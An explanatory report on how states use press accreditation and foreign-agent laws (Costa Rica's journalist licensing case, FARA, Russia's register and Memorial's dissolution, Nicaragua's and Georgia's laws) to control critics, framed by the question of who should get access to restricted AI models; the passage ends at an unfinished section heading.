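# State accreditation of the press and NGOs as political control, and what it implies for access to restricted AI

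## What accreditation is and when it is lawful

Accreditation is an authority's decision that a person or organization qualifies for a status, place or resource that others do not get. Parliaments accredit reporters for the press gallery, the United Nations accredits non-governmental organizations (NGOs) that want to speak at its meetings, and some governments decide who may work as a journalist at all. Many of these decisions are routine. They become a means of political control when journalists and NGOs investigate the authority that accredits them, since it can then shut out its critics while appearing to apply a neutral rule.

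A restricted model is an AI model, or a version of one with fewer safeguards, that only selected users may have because others could misuse it. In 2026 the United States government began to influence who those users are. Some people want them to include watchdogs (courts, legislatures, journalists and NGOs), who could then use the strongest models for oversight work, meaning finding and exposing abuses by governments and companies. If a government chose which watchdogs got a model, it would be accrediting them, and governments have long accredited journalists and NGOs.

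### Five instruments

The instruments differ mainly in what a person or group loses when the authority refuses.

Where a *licence to practise* is required, working without one is unlawful. Until 1995, Costa Rica allowed only members of a professional association created by its legislature to work as reporters, and its courts convicted people who reported without joining. Where a press card is a licence of this kind, a journalist who loses it can no longer lawfully report.

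A *credential* gives its holder access to a particular place or event. A reporter without one can still publish, but cannot report from inside. The state does not have to choose who gets access itself. In Canada, a private association, the Parliamentary Press Gallery, administers access to the precincts of Parliament. Robert Gauthier, publisher of the *National Capital News*, complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. He said he had received only a temporary pass with limited privileges and could not get access on the same terms as other reporters.

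A *registration to receive money* controls an organization's income. Under India's Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act, an NGO needs government registration before it may accept funds from abroad.

A *stigmatizing label* lets people keep working but makes them announce that they are suspect. Russia requires those on its register of foreign agents to label what they publish as the work of a foreign agent. This damages their standing with readers, sources and donors.

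The last instrument is a *state-sponsored substitute*, the government-organized non-governmental organization or GONGO, which is independent in form but set up or steered by a state. Suppose a ministry founds a human-rights association, pays its staff and picks its chair, and the association then takes one of the civil society seats at an international hearing. The ministry has refused nobody, but independent groups have one fewer seat available to them.

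Accreditation is in effect a licence when reporters need it before they may publish. The UN Human Rights Committee (2023) decided complaints by journalists whom Belarus had sanctioned for producing and distributing media content without accreditation.

### What the rules are for

Accreditation is hard to judge because the official reasons for it are sometimes genuine. Press rooms have too few chairs for every reporter, and guards need to know who is standing near a head of government. Some charities are frauds that donors cannot easily identify, and foreign governments sometimes pay for campaigns that look home-grown. The trouble is usually that the rule does not fit the reason. A shortage of chairs justifies limiting how many reporters attend a meeting, but not deciding who may write about it afterwards.

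Other governments cite the US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) as their model for laws on covert foreign influence. Congress passed it in the run-up to the Second World War to combat foreign propaganda. Revisions in 1942, 1966 and 1995 moved it towards lobbying, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA)*. The Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes its central purpose as transparency, so that the government and the public know the source of information that foreign agents use to influence American opinion, policy and laws, and can judge it with that in mind.

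ICNL (2026), the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which campaigns for a narrower statute, breaks the duty to register into four questions:

1. Is there a foreign principal? Foreign governments and political parties count, but so do foreign companies, foundations and charities, and nearly any individual outside the United States.
2. Is the person that principal's agent? The statute, as printed in the Department of Justice's *FARA Index and Act*, covers employees and representatives and also anyone who acts "at the order, request, or under the direction or control" of the principal. It extends to people who act in the same way for an intermediary that a foreign principal directs, controls or largely finances.
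3. Does the agent do something in the United States that the Act covers? This includes lobbying officials, trying to sway the public on US policy, public relations work, and collecting or handing out money for the principal.
4. Does an exemption apply? There are exemptions for ordinary commerce, legal representation, humanitarian fundraising, academic and religious work, and activity that does not predominantly serve a foreign interest. The person who claims an exemption has to prove it.

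Unlike laws under which foreign money alone is enough, FARA requires an agency relationship, so a grant from abroad does not by itself oblige an American NGO to register. ICNL cites a March 2024 advisory opinion in which the Justice Department excused a US nonprofit from registering, although it had a grant from a foreign nonprofit and engaged in covered activities. The US nonprofit was pursuing its own objectives, the foreign funder did not significantly influence the work, and no foreign government directed it.

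The boundary is still unclear, because the Act does not define "request". The Congressional Research Service notes in a separate legal overview that the Act's idea of agency is broader than the one courts traditionally apply elsewhere. Read literally, the Act could cover an American group that runs a campaign because a sister organization abroad asked it to, even if no money changed hands, unless an exemption applied.

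Who decides whether the definition applies matters as much as the definition itself. Under FARA, people judge for themselves whether they must register, rather than having an official add them to the register, and they may ask the Department for an opinion. If the Department thinks someone should have registered, it can send a letter of inquiry, ask a federal court to order registration, or prosecute. To convict, it must prove a willful violation, which carries a maximum of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Those who register must file a detailed statement and a supplement every six months, pay $305 per principal with each filing, open their books to inspection, and state on their materials for whom they distribute them.

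That is a lighter regime than most of those in the chapters that follow, but ICNL objects that it still stigmatizes independent groups and can endanger foreign dissidents whose contacts become public. Its account of how enforcement has shifted is a stronger criticism. The Justice Department aimed the Act at Nazi propaganda during World War II, at alleged communists, including the civil rights activist W. E. B. Du Bois, in the McCarthy era, and at lobbyists for foreign governments from the 1960s. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to limit criminal cases to conduct resembling traditional espionage. Seven months later, with the statute unchanged, the president issued a memorandum directing terrorism task forces to investigate NGOs with close foreign ties for possible violations.

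### The Costa Rican case

The leading authority on licensing journalists arose from Costa Rica's prosecution of Stephen Schmidt, a US citizen who had lived there for ten years. He worked for the *Tico Times*, an English-language weekly, as technical adviser, translator and copy editor, and also wrote articles. Law No. 4420 of 1969 reserved the functions of a journalist for members of the Colegio de Periodistas, the association of journalists, and in general only journalism graduates could join. Non-members could work as columnists or commentators, but not as reporters.

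In April 1980 the Colegio reported Schmidt to prosecutors for illegal exercise of a profession. He had a journalism degree from a Costa Rican university, and accounts differ on why he was not a member. The World Press Freedom Committee (1985) and other press groups wrote in a brief supporting him that graduates of his university could not join. According to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Resolution Nº 17/84* (1984), he did not seek membership because he believed the state had no right to demand it.

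A criminal court acquitted him in January 1983, finding that he had merely exercised the freedom of expression protected by Article 13 of the American Convention on Human Rights. In June the Supreme Court reversed the acquittal, gave him a suspended sentence of three months and had him entered in the register of offenders. The Colegio's regulations excluded foreigners with a criminal record, so his conviction for working without membership also barred him from becoming a member.

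Schmidt took his case to the Commission and lost. The Commission considered that compulsory membership did not restrict expression as long as the association protected the free flow of information, did not control that information, and was run by journalists, not only officials.

Costa Rica then asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights for an advisory opinion on its own law, an unusual step for a government that had won. The Inter American Press Association, a publishers' group that opposed licensing, had pressed for this because it had no standing to ask the Court itself. The government told the judges that at least ten other countries in the hemisphere had similar laws. The Court responded with *Advisory Opinion OC-5/85* (1985).

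The government's main defence was that journalists may be organized into a colegio, as lawyers and doctors are. The core of the Court's opinion is its answer that no single Convention right describes the work of lawyers or doctors, whereas journalists seek, receive and impart information, which is exactly what Article 13 guarantees everyone the freedom to do. A professional journalist is only someone who has chosen to exercise that freedom regularly and for pay, so requiring a licence to practise journalism means requiring a licence to exercise the freedom itself.

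Supporters also claimed that licensing secured ethical and truthful reporting. The judges replied that the public interest lies in the greatest possible amount of information, and that controlling expression in the name of correctness can lead to great abuse. They took more seriously the Colegio's argument that, without compulsory membership, media owners would have complete control over who works as a journalist. The Court agreed that journalists' independence needs protection, but said a law can protect everyone who practises journalism without confining the practice to a limited group.

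The Court held unanimously that compulsory licensing violates Article 13 if it denies any person full use of the news media, and that Costa Rica's Law No. 4420 did so. This left some room for regulating the profession. Judge Máximo Cisneros, who thought journalists' associations useful, wrote separately that Costa Rica could keep the Colegio under an amended law, and the Court itself accepted that journalists might have a code of ethics with penalties. The Court also considered licensing less serious than censorship, which it regarded as the extreme violation.

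An advisory opinion does not bind a state as a judgment does, and the Costa Rican courts went on applying the law. In January 1989 one of them sentenced Roger Ajun Blanco to six months, again suspended, for working illegally as a journalist. He challenged the statute, and on 9 May 1995 the Constitutional Court annulled the membership rule. It relied largely on the Convention and the 1985 opinion, according to the Inter American Press Association's *Costa Rica* (1995), and it allowed everyone sentenced under the rule to seek to overturn their sentence. Two months later, Costa Rica's president declared his "total support" for licensing. The Constitutional Court has since confirmed, according to Q Costa Rica's *Sala IV reiterates that university degree is not a requirement*, that a journalist is anyone who regularly works at informing the public, with or without a degree.

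### The three-part test

The reasoning in the Costa Rican case rests on a test that human-rights bodies apply to restrictions on expression generally. A restriction must have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary for that aim. The reference text for the Covenant is the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011), which interprets the article on freedom of expression.

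A statute meets the requirement of *legality* only if the public has access to it, it is precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it, and it does not give officials unfettered discretion. A Belarusian journalist ran into a problem with legality in 2014. After state officials refused him accreditation, he argued in a Minsk court that the media law's article on accreditation procedure contains no grounds for limiting a journalist's access, according to the UN Human Rights Committee's file on his complaint. If he read the article correctly, no rule allowed the officials to refuse him.

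The *legitimate aims* form a closed list: the rights and reputations of others, national security, public order, and public health or morals. This part of the test probably excludes little in practice, since almost any government can describe its purpose as security or order. But the Committee requires a restriction to serve the purpose for which the legislature made it, so a court can at least ask whether it is being misused.

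*Necessity* is usually the deciding requirement. In its 1985 opinion, the Inter-American Court adopted the European Court's view that a restriction must answer a "pressing social need", and that being useful, reasonable or desirable is not enough. If several measures would achieve the aim, the state must choose the one that restricts the right least. The UN Committee requires the state to show the precise threat in the individual case and a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat. Penalizing a journalist or an outlet solely for criticizing the government can never be necessary.

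Paragraph 44 of the general comment applies all this to journalists. Because bloggers and others who publish their own work share the function of journalism with full-time reporters, general state systems for registering or licensing journalists are incompatible with the Covenant. States may use limited accreditation only where it is necessary to give journalists privileged access to certain places or events. They must apply it without discrimination and on objective criteria that take account of the wide range of people who do journalism.

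If a press room has fifty seats and three hundred applicants, a rota or a lottery would satisfy paragraph 44, and a preference for reporters who cover the institution every week very likely would too. A criterion such as "responsible media" would not, because it would let officials choose according to their own tastes. Nor would withdrawing a pass after a hostile question, because that would penalize criticism. Paragraph 44 does not ask authorities to give reasons or arrange appeals when they refuse a credential, although the Committee asks for both elsewhere in the comment when authorities refuse a request for information.

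NGOs can also rely on freedom of association. Article 16 of the American Convention lets states restrict it on similar terms, by law, for listed aims, and only as far as is necessary in a democratic society. The same questions therefore apply to a registration requirement or a label. The argument over disclosure laws like FARA is mostly about necessity. ICNL wants to limit "foreign principal" to governments and political parties, which would still expose covert state influence without covering a charity that has a partner abroad.

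A government-organised NGO (GONGO) is harder to challenge legally, because a government that founds its own association does not formally restrict anyone. Control over resources raises a similar problem, but Article 13(3) of the American Convention on Human Rights forbids indirect restrictions on expression, such as the abuse of "government or private controls" over newsprint, radio frequencies and equipment used to disseminate information. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights observed in 1985 that neither the European Convention on Human Rights nor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights contains a comparable clause.

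## Russia: the foreign-agent register

Russia's foreign-agent law began in 2012 as a disclosure rule for certain NGOs. By 2026 the Ministry of Justice could put almost anyone on its register. People on it could not teach, run for office or sell advertising, and after a single administrative offence (a minor breach that normally brings a fine) they could face a criminal charge. Unlike FARA, the US law that Russian officials say it follows, the Russian law has never required people to act for a foreign principal to count as agents.

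### What each change added

The original law covered Russian NGOs that received money or property from abroad and engaged in "political activity". According to the text in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Ecodefence and Others v. Russia* (2022), this meant political activity of any kind, "including" in the interests of the foreign donor, so an NGO could qualify without doing anything for a foreigner. Money from a Russian organization also counted as foreign if that organization had received funds from abroad. NGOs that qualified had to apply for registration, label everything they published, and send the ministry quarterly accounts, a report every six months and an annual audit.

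Olga Abramenko (2025) writes in *How the Kremlin's 'Foreign Agents' Law Strangled Freedom in Russia*, an opinion piece, that most NGOs refused to apply for registration. In June 2014 parliament gave the Ministry of Justice the power to register them without their consent. In 2016 it redefined political activity to include observing elections, running opinion polls and publishing views on the decisions of state bodies, if the aim was to influence state policy. The law exempted charity, health care, culture and the protection of plants and animals. Officials nevertheless registered one NGO for cleaning river banks and restoring forests, and another for activities that included handing out free condoms and syringes.

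The law has covered the media since November 2017. The ministry first listed Voice of America, the television channel Current Time, the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL), and six RFE/RL projects. From December 2019 it could list individuals who received money from abroad and helped to produce or spread a listed outlet's material. A year later parliament extended the law to anyone who received foreign money and engaged in political activity, and barred the media from mentioning a foreign agent without stating that status.

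In July 2022 a single new act replaced all these provisions and no longer required a foreign agent to have received money. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Kobaliya and Others v. Russia* (2024), a foreign agent is now anyone who has received foreign support or is "under foreign influence in other forms" and who does one of several things, such as spreading information to the general public. Support includes "methodological guidance", and influence includes persuasion. On that wording, a Russian blogger who took a free online course from a German university would meet the first condition, and she would meet the second with her next public post.

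The act also bars foreign agents from holding public office, sitting on election commissions, organizing public events, teaching minors, working in state schools or universities, and receiving state grants. Shops must sell their books in opaque wrapping marked "18+". In March 2024 parliament banned advertising in their media, and in April it barred them from all teaching, according to *Foreign agents*, a country briefing by the European Union Agency for Asylum. The April law also let the ministry list people for helping foreign organizations that act "contrary" to Russia's interests. A month later foreign agents lost the right to stand for election, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russia's Legislative Minefield* (2024).

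Until October 2025, prosecutors could open a criminal case only after two administrative offences within a year. Now one offence is enough, and the maximum sentence is two years in prison, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Signs Law Making It Easier to Prosecute 'Foreign Agents'*.

On 9 June 2026 the State Duma, the lower house, approved further amendments, which ICNL's *Amendments to Russia's Foreign Agents Legislation* (2026) summarizes. Banks must give the authorities a foreign agent's account data within three working days of a request. Foreign agents may no longer commission or carry "social advertising", such as public health campaigns. The amendments also exempt foreign-agent rules from a general law that protects people against unpredictable official requirements.

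### How the ministry makes a designation

The Ministry of Justice adds names to the register almost every Friday, without applying to a court. It publishes each person's full name, date of birth, tax number and social security number, with the grounds for the entry. Those who object have to sue after they are listed.

The evidence for a listing can be very thin. The ministry listed the League of Voters Foundation, an independent election monitor, over a donation of less than three euros that the foundation could not have traced to a foreigner. It listed Artem Vazhenkov, who coordinated election observers, because he had cashed in airline bonus miles with someone who was not Russian. In an earlier case, a hotel in Oslo overcharged a Russian education centre for conference rooms, and officials treated the refund as foreign funding. The European Court of Human Rights found that the authorities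 had produced no evidence in any of the cases before it in 2024 that a foreign entity controlled or directed the applicants.

Russian courts have mostly ruled against NGOs in cases over the foreign-agent law. By July 2015 the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights had counted at least 189 cases, with at least 28 rulings for the NGOs and at least 121 against them. The Constitutional Court had upheld the law in April 2014, holding that the amount, form and duration of foreign funding made no difference. It objected only to the high minimum fines, which prevented judges from considering an organization's means.

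In theory, an NGO can leave the register. Under the procedure of March 2015, it could do so if it closed down, or if an inspection confirmed that for a year it had received no foreign money or had not engaged in political activity. Sakhalin Environment Watch gave up foreign funding as soon as it was on the register and applied to leave. The authorities refused, saying that it first had to return everything foreign donors had given it since it was founded. Golos, an election-monitoring association, turned down prize money from Norway, but a court held that it had still received the money because it had exercised "the authority of an owner" by refusing it. A later review, which the Ombudsman requested, overturned that ruling.

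The Russian government told the European Court of Human Rights that the ministry had taken at least sixteen of the NGOs suing Russia off the register. Removal can be temporary. The Movement for Human Rights was removed in 2015 and relisted in 2019, and a court later dissolved it. Abramenko writes that removal almost always means the organization has closed. Under the amendments of June 2026, anyone whose application for removal fails must wait a year before reapplying.

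### What the status costs

Nasiliu.net was Russia's leading support centre for victims of domestic violence. The authorities fined the centre and its founder, Anna Rivina, for failing to register. Rivina said that once the centre was on the register, it lost the right to hold events and then to do educational work. Fewer people dared to approach it, and more and more service providers refused to help. In September 2025 it lost its donations from Russia, and in October it announced that it was closing, without a court having dissolved it.

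NGOs could avoid the label by refusing foreign money, but many had nothing to replace it with, and state grants went largely to groups loyal to the government. The Moscow Helsinki Group, one of the country's oldest rights organizations, refused foreign money. It cut staff, cancelled its annual training courses and reduced its monitoring in the regions.

The first effect of the status on journalists is paperwork. Lyudmila Savitskaya was one of the first individuals the ministry listed. It cited money she had received from RFE/RL, her work on RFE/RL projects already on the register, and her social media activity. She then had to put the official notice on everything she published, including posts on her personal accounts, in type twice the size of the text. On some social networks, the notice almost filled the maximum length of a post. She also had to report her personal spending to the ministry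 and set up a Russian legal entity within a month, which was then added to the register too.

The ban on advertising most hurt journalists with their own large audiences. Yuriy Dud, known for his YouTube interviews, and Yelizaveta Osetinskaya, who runs financial media, could no longer pay their editorial teams from advertising.

The label may also shrink an outlet's audience. In a 2023 survey by the All-Russian Centre for the Study of Public Opinion, 61% of respondents defined foreign agents as traitors who spread lies about Russia for money from unfriendly states. If an outlet they followed received the label, 24% said they would stop using it and 14% said they would use it less, while 46% said the label would make no difference. Respondents may not act as they told the pollster, but advertisers and sources have reason to take the answers seriously.

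The register has grown quickly. More than 1,200 people and organizations had been added to it by mid-2026, according to Meduza's *Russia's State Duma tightens rules for 'foreign agents'* (2026). The number who hold the status today is probably lower, since the register keeps the names of those the ministry has removed. The Russian rights monitor OVD-Info counted 215 designations in 2025 (178 individuals and 37 organizations), up from 169 in 2024. As of October 2025, 327 of the entries were journalists and media outlets.

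Deputy justice minister Oleg Sviridenko has said that officials found foreign funding in only 4% of the 2025 designations, or about nine of the 215 that OVD-Info counted. The label therefore gives readers almost no information about who pays the author, although the law was originally justified as a way to provide it.

Prosecutions have increased as well. EUAA cites a count of 150 politically motivated criminal cases against foreign agents in 2024, while OVD-Info found that 29 cases that year concerned evasion of a foreign agent's duties. The counts may not be directly comparable, but they suggest that most of the charges came under other laws and that the register helps the authorities choose whom to prosecute. A human rights lawyer whom EUAA interviewed in October 2025 said that Federal Security Service officers follow the public activity of people on the register, with separate observers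 for writers, clergy, bloggers and other groups. The lawyer estimated that 25 to 30% of foreign agents faced criminal charges, but no published count confirms this.

Exile protects foreign agents less than it did. Since June 2025 courts have been able to punish them in their absence for administrative offences committed abroad. In July 2026 parliament unanimously passed a package aimed at Russians abroad who are "evading punishment", including foreign agents, according to *Russia*, an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW. Vladimir Putin had not yet signed the laws when the analysis appeared. They would cut those affected off from their bank accounts and property in Russia, take away their right to inherit, and deny them consular services, including passport renewal. Pyotr Tolstoy, a deputy speaker of the Duma, openly said that taking away their property rights was meant to silence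 critics.

### The dissolution of Memorial

Memorial was two organizations. International Memorial documented Soviet political repression, and the Memorial Human Rights Centre kept a list of present-day political prisoners. Both were on the register, and the authorities fined them over missing labels. Fines on International Memorial and its chairman came to 4.5 million roubles in twenty sets of proceedings, and fines on the Centre came to 1.6 million in eight. The unlabelled items included a database of victims of Soviet repression, a map of Soviet terror in Moscow and a board game.

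Prosecutors then asked the courts to dissolve both organizations for "gross and repetitive" violations. On 28 December 2021 the Supreme Court ordered International Memorial dissolved, and the next day the Moscow City Court did the same to the Centre. The courts reasoned that the two had deprived citizens of reliable information about them by "concealing" their status. Yet the Russian government had defended the law in Strasbourg by telling the judges that it did not provide for dissolving an organization that failed to register.

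On 29 December the European Court of Human Rights instructed Russia, which was still bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, to suspend the dissolutions while the court considered the case. Russia's Supreme Court refused a stay in March 2022, finding no risk of irreparable harm. On 5 April the authorities struck International Memorial off the state register. They also seized its Moscow office and bank account. Later that year Memorial shared the Nobel Peace Prize.

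In 2024, the Court found that the dissolutions had rested mainly on the organizations' failure to label websites, before the law formally required labels there, and to stamp one book at a book fair.

### Does the law mirror FARA?

The Russian government argued before the European Court of Human Rights that it regulated foreign-funded groups as other countries do, citing the US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). The argument has some basis, because FARA also defines political activity and foreign principals broadly.

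FARA requires an agency relationship between a group and a foreign principal. The Russian law originally accepted a payment of any size, for any purpose, as a sufficient foreign link, and since 2022 it has not required a payment at all. Yekaterinburg Memorial, for example, had received nothing directly from abroad, but International Memorial had paid its insurance, electricity and telephone bills for two years. Because International Memorial was already a foreign agent, officials treated those payments as foreign financing. An American group in that position would not have to register under FARA unless it was also acting for a foreign principal.

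The US Justice Department also has to prove its case in court, whereas the Russian ministry adds the name itself. The European Court of Human Rights described Russia's presumption that foreign money meant foreign control as impossible to rebut, because evidence of independence was legally irrelevant. The Russian government argued that NGOs must bear the risk of not knowing where their money came from, because the law would be hard to enforce if the state had to prove they knew.

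The American law, FARA, requires only disclosure, so a registrant who files on time can go on working. In Russia, the bans on teaching, public office and advertising apply even to people who comply with every rule. Russian officials call FARA harsher, which is partly true of the maximum prison terms. FARA allows five years, while Russia allows two, or five for someone who gathers military information without registering. The Russian authorities also treated each unlabelled RFE/RL publication as a separate offence, which produced 1,044 cases and fines of 948.8 million roubles, about 16 million euros, for the broadcaster and its director.

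FARA registrants must also label their materials, so the Court went too far when it called the labelling duty unique to the Russian system. The Russian duty is far wider, though, because it covers everything a foreign agent publishes, on any subject. The authorities fined the environmental campaigner Andrey Rudomakha 100,000 roubles over an unlabelled obituary.

The government also claimed that "agent" was a neutral word and that its link with spying was a Soviet-era stereotype. Yet Russia had objected to its own representative at the European Court being called "Agent", the usual title, and the Court had agreed not to use it.

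### The Strasbourg judgments

*Ecodefence* came first, in June 2022. Seventy-three NGOs had complained, some about events almost ten years earlier. The Court accepted that making NGO funding more transparent can be a legitimate aim, but found that nobody could predict what counted as "political activity" or "foreign funding", and that Russian judges had not restrained officials' wide discretion. That alone would have decided the case, because a restriction has to rest on a foreseeable law. The Court also considered whether the special status was necessary. It found that the government had identified no gap or risk of abuse in the previous rules that would justify creating the status, and that the fines were out of proportion to offences that were essentially clerical.

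In *Kobaliya*, in October 2024, the Court joined 107 applications, many of them from journalists, bloggers and election observers whom the later amendments had brought under the law. The judges found that requiring people to put the "foreign agent" label on everything they published forced them to spread a message about themselves that they rejected, which violated their right to remain silent. Judge Georgios Serghides noted in a separate opinion that the Court had never before developed its reasoning on that right. The judges also found that the published personal data, the spending reports and the bans on whole professions violated the right to private life. They wrote that the legislation "bears the hallmarks of a totalitarian regime".

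The European Court of Human Rights reached this finding without hearing a defence of the 2022 act, because Russia had stopped filing arguments in cases that the Court sent it after 16 March 2022. The judges did not rule separately on whether the act's wording was clear enough. Nor did they rule on the complaint that Russia had restricted these rights for a hidden purpose, which is a separate violation under the Convention. The Court's *Judgment concerning the Russian Federation* (2024), a short official summary, nevertheless describes the legislation as intended to punish and intimidate.

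Neither judgment changed anything inside Russia. Parliament responded to *Ecodefence* a month later with the broader act of July 2022. Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention on 16 September 2022, and the Court can rule only on events before that date, so it cannot rule on later designations. The *Kobaliya* applicants asked the Court to order the repeal of the foreign-agent laws, but it answered that its judgments are "essentially declaratory" and that it cannot require a state to change its legislation.

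The European Court of Human Rights could order only monetary remedies. The largest award, 955,440 euros, went to RFE/RL's Russian service and its director, according to Sakartvelos Ambebi's *Russia Lost Another Case at Strasbourg Court on "Foreign Agents" Legislation*, a Georgian news report. By then the service was bankrupt after fines of more than a billion roubles. The applicants complained that Russia persistently refused to pay such awards. Russia is still legally obliged to pay them, and the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers still supervises compliance, although Russia has left the Council.

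### "Undesirable" and "extremist"

The foreign-agent label is the mildest of three that the Russian authorities use against independent groups. The Norwegian environmental organization behind Naturvernforbundet's *Civil society conditions in Russia* explains how they differ:

| Label | Used against | Who decides | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign agent | Any person or organization | Ministry of Justice | Work may continue, under the bans and duties described above |
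| Undesirable | Foreign and international organizations | Prosecutor General, without a court | Taking part in the organization's activities can lead to prosecution, after one administrative offence |
| Extremist | Mainly Russian organizations | A court | All activity is a crime, and so is taking part in it |

More than 380 organizations were on Russia's "undesirable" list by July 2026. The designation is especially dangerous for people in Russia who work with foreign partners, because a project that was lawful when it began can become evidence against them. In *Case of Andrey Rylkov Foundation and Others v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found that the law had no explicit criteria for the conduct it punished and that the authorities had applied it retrospectively. An organization can also receive one label after the other. The Moscow Times was designated a foreign agent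 and then an undesirable organization, which exposes its staff to prosecution.

The "extremist" label requires a court ruling, but its target need not be an organization in any ordinary sense. In November 2023 the Supreme Court applied it to the "International LGBT Movement". Since 2025, merely belonging to an extremist organization's social media chat can count as taking part in its activities.

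Russia designated Memorial an extremist organization in April 2026, according to Naturvernforbundet, four years after the authorities struck International Memorial off the register of legal entities. In between, the Justice Ministry individually listed many of Memorial's members as foreign agents. Anyone in Russia who gives Memorial money now risks being charged with financing extremism, as donors to the Anti-Corruption Foundation, founded by the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, already are. The cases against the foundation's donors had 91 defendants in 2025 and 87 in the first half of 2026.

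Those figures come from Political Prisoners Memorial's *Barometer of Repression* (2026), a quarterly review. Political Prisoners Memorial took over the Human Rights Centre's list of political prisoners in April 2022 and was still publishing after the extremist ruling. On 30 June 2026 its list contained 1,680 names.

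## Nicaragua and Georgia: foreign-agent laws outside Russia

Nicaragua passed a foreign-agent law in 2020, and within four years its government had closed most of the country's non-profit organizations. Georgia adopted a disclosure rule in 2024, which many of the affected groups refused to obey. A year later it required government approval for foreign grants. Kyrgyzstan adopted a foreign-agent law in 2024 and El Salvador in 2025.

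### Nicaragua: closure by paperwork

In 2018 President Daniel Ortega put down protests against his rule in a crackdown that killed more than 300 people, according to the UN. On 15 October 2020 the National Assembly approved Law 1040. The opening of the *Ley de Regulación de Agentes Extranjeros* (Asamblea Nacional de Nicaragua, 2020) cites as justification the constitution's article on sovereignty, which treats any foreign interference in the country's affairs as an attack on the life of the people.

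The law covers people and organizations, Nicaraguan or foreign, that receive foreign money and use it for activities that lead to foreign interference or threaten the country's independence or its "economic and political stability", according to the law firm García & Bodán's *Law on the Regulation of Foreign Agents in Nicaragua*. A union that used a foreign grant to organize a strike could count as a threat to that stability. Foreign agents must register with the interior ministry, account to it for their foreign funds and stay out of domestic politics. The interior minister issued the detailed rules on supervising and punishing them in January 2021.

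Most of the closures came after a second statute, Law 1115 on non-profit organizations, took effect on 6 May 2022. Officials could now close a group over a missing financial statement, without arguing that it served foreigners. UN human rights bodies called the law vague and its application arbitrary, according to *General situation* by ISHR, which tracks reprisals against people who work with the UN. In November 2023 the ministry closed 25 groups for failing to report their finances, according to The Tico Times' *Nicaragua Targets 25 More NGOs in Crackdown* (2023).

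The procedure also became simpler. In mid-2022 the National Assembly was still closing groups at the government's request, 487 of them in a single month, according to a UN story in Global Issues' *Nicaragua* (2022). By late 2023 the ministry was ordering closures itself and printing them in the official gazette. Nobody has published a consistent annual series, but running totals show the pace:

| Date | Total closed | Source |
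|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | more than 700 | Global Issues |
| January 2023 | more than 3,000 | ICNL |
| November 2023 | about 3,500 | The Tico Times |
| August 2024 | more than 5,100 | The Tico Times |
| November 2024 | about 5,600 | The Tico Times |

Nicaragua's government closed some 2,300 groups in the six months to January 2023, and 1,500 on one day in August 2024. The totals are not exact. According to ISHR, the UN Secretary-General's 2025 report gives 5,437 closures since 2018, which is lower than the newspaper's figure for the previous November. Either number is large for a country where the government estimated in March 2022 that 6,566 non-profits were registered. ICNL puts cancellations since then at over 5,500, or about five in every six.

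Few of these groups could have been watchdogs. Most of those closed in August 2024 were religious, and almost 400 of the first 3,000 closed were international organizations working in Nicaragua. A batch of twelve closed in November 2024 included a Swiss development foundation, two medical groups and a sports organization. Only around 20 more closed in 2025, probably because few were left.

The state also took property. Of the 25 groups closed in November 2023, twelve lost their assets. In April 2024 the ministry cancelled fifteen more, and the assets of the nine it accused of not reporting their finances went to the state, according to The Tico Times. The gazette recorded the other six as voluntary dissolutions. Confiscations of buildings, land and equipment continued in 2025, according to Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Nicaragua 2025*. These seizures make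 the closures harder to reverse, because a group that regained its registration under a different government would still have to replace its clinic or school.

### Georgia: two registers that few joined

Georgian Dream, the ruling party, introduced its first foreign-influence bill in March 2023 and withdrew it after widespread protests. It brought the bill back in spring 2024. Protests resumed and President Salome Zourabichvili vetoed the bill, but parliament overrode her veto.

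Georgia's Law on Transparency of Foreign Influence requires NGOs and media outlets that get more than 20% of their annual income from a "foreign power" to register as serving that power's interests. A foreign power can be any foreign citizen, or any organization set up outside Georgian law, according to Human Rights Watch's *Georgia* (2026), which combines analysis of the laws with interviews of 15 activists, lawyers and NGO leaders. A village association that got a quarter of its income from one Canadian citizen would therefore have to register. The threshold makes the law narrower than Russia's, which counted a payment of any size, but both laws treat foreign money as proof that a group serves foreign interests.

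Groups that do not register face a fine of 25,000 lari (about $9,330) a year. The Justice Ministry can also register them without their consent and demand their records. One disability rights group considered registering until it saw that the ministry wanted medical data about the people it helped, which it had no right to disclose.

By January 2026, 385 of Georgia's 3,987 active non-commercial organizations had registered. Many of the others probably have no foreign income, so they may not have refused. Of 136 organizations that jointly challenged the law in the European Court of Human Rights, only three registered, but these were committed opponents of the law. An expert appointed by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) found that by 20 February 2026 the authorities had not yet fined any organization for refusing to register.

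In April 2025 parliament passed a second law, the Foreign Agents Registration Act, and left the first in force. Its drafters wrote in the explanatory note that the 2024 law had failed because most groups with foreign funding would not register. The ruling party presented the new act as a direct translation of the US law of the same name (FARA), according to OC Media's *Council of Europe's Venice Commission recommends repeal of several restrictive Georgian laws*. Both acts set a maximum prison term of five years.

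The Georgian act nevertheless differs from FARA in at least two ways. Human Rights Watch reads it as covering anyone who acts under a foreign principal's direction, request, control *or financing* and does something officials regard as advancing that principal's interests, such as telling international partners about the state of democracy or human rights in Georgia. If officials apply the act this way, receiving a grant and reporting to the donor could make a group an agent, whereas FARA requires more than foreign money. The Georgian authorities can also put a person on the register themselves, as Russia's can.

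This register has stayed almost empty. Human Rights Watch found 12 agents on it in December 2025, but Sputnik Грузия, a Russian state outlet, reported in September 2026 that none had ever appeared (*Борьба с иностранными агентами принесла результаты в Грузии*, 2026). In summer 2025 the Anti-Corruption Bureau, which then enforced the act, warned at least seven organizations that they risked criminal liability for not registering. Five replied with legal arguments that the act did not apply to them and got no response.

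### Permission to receive money

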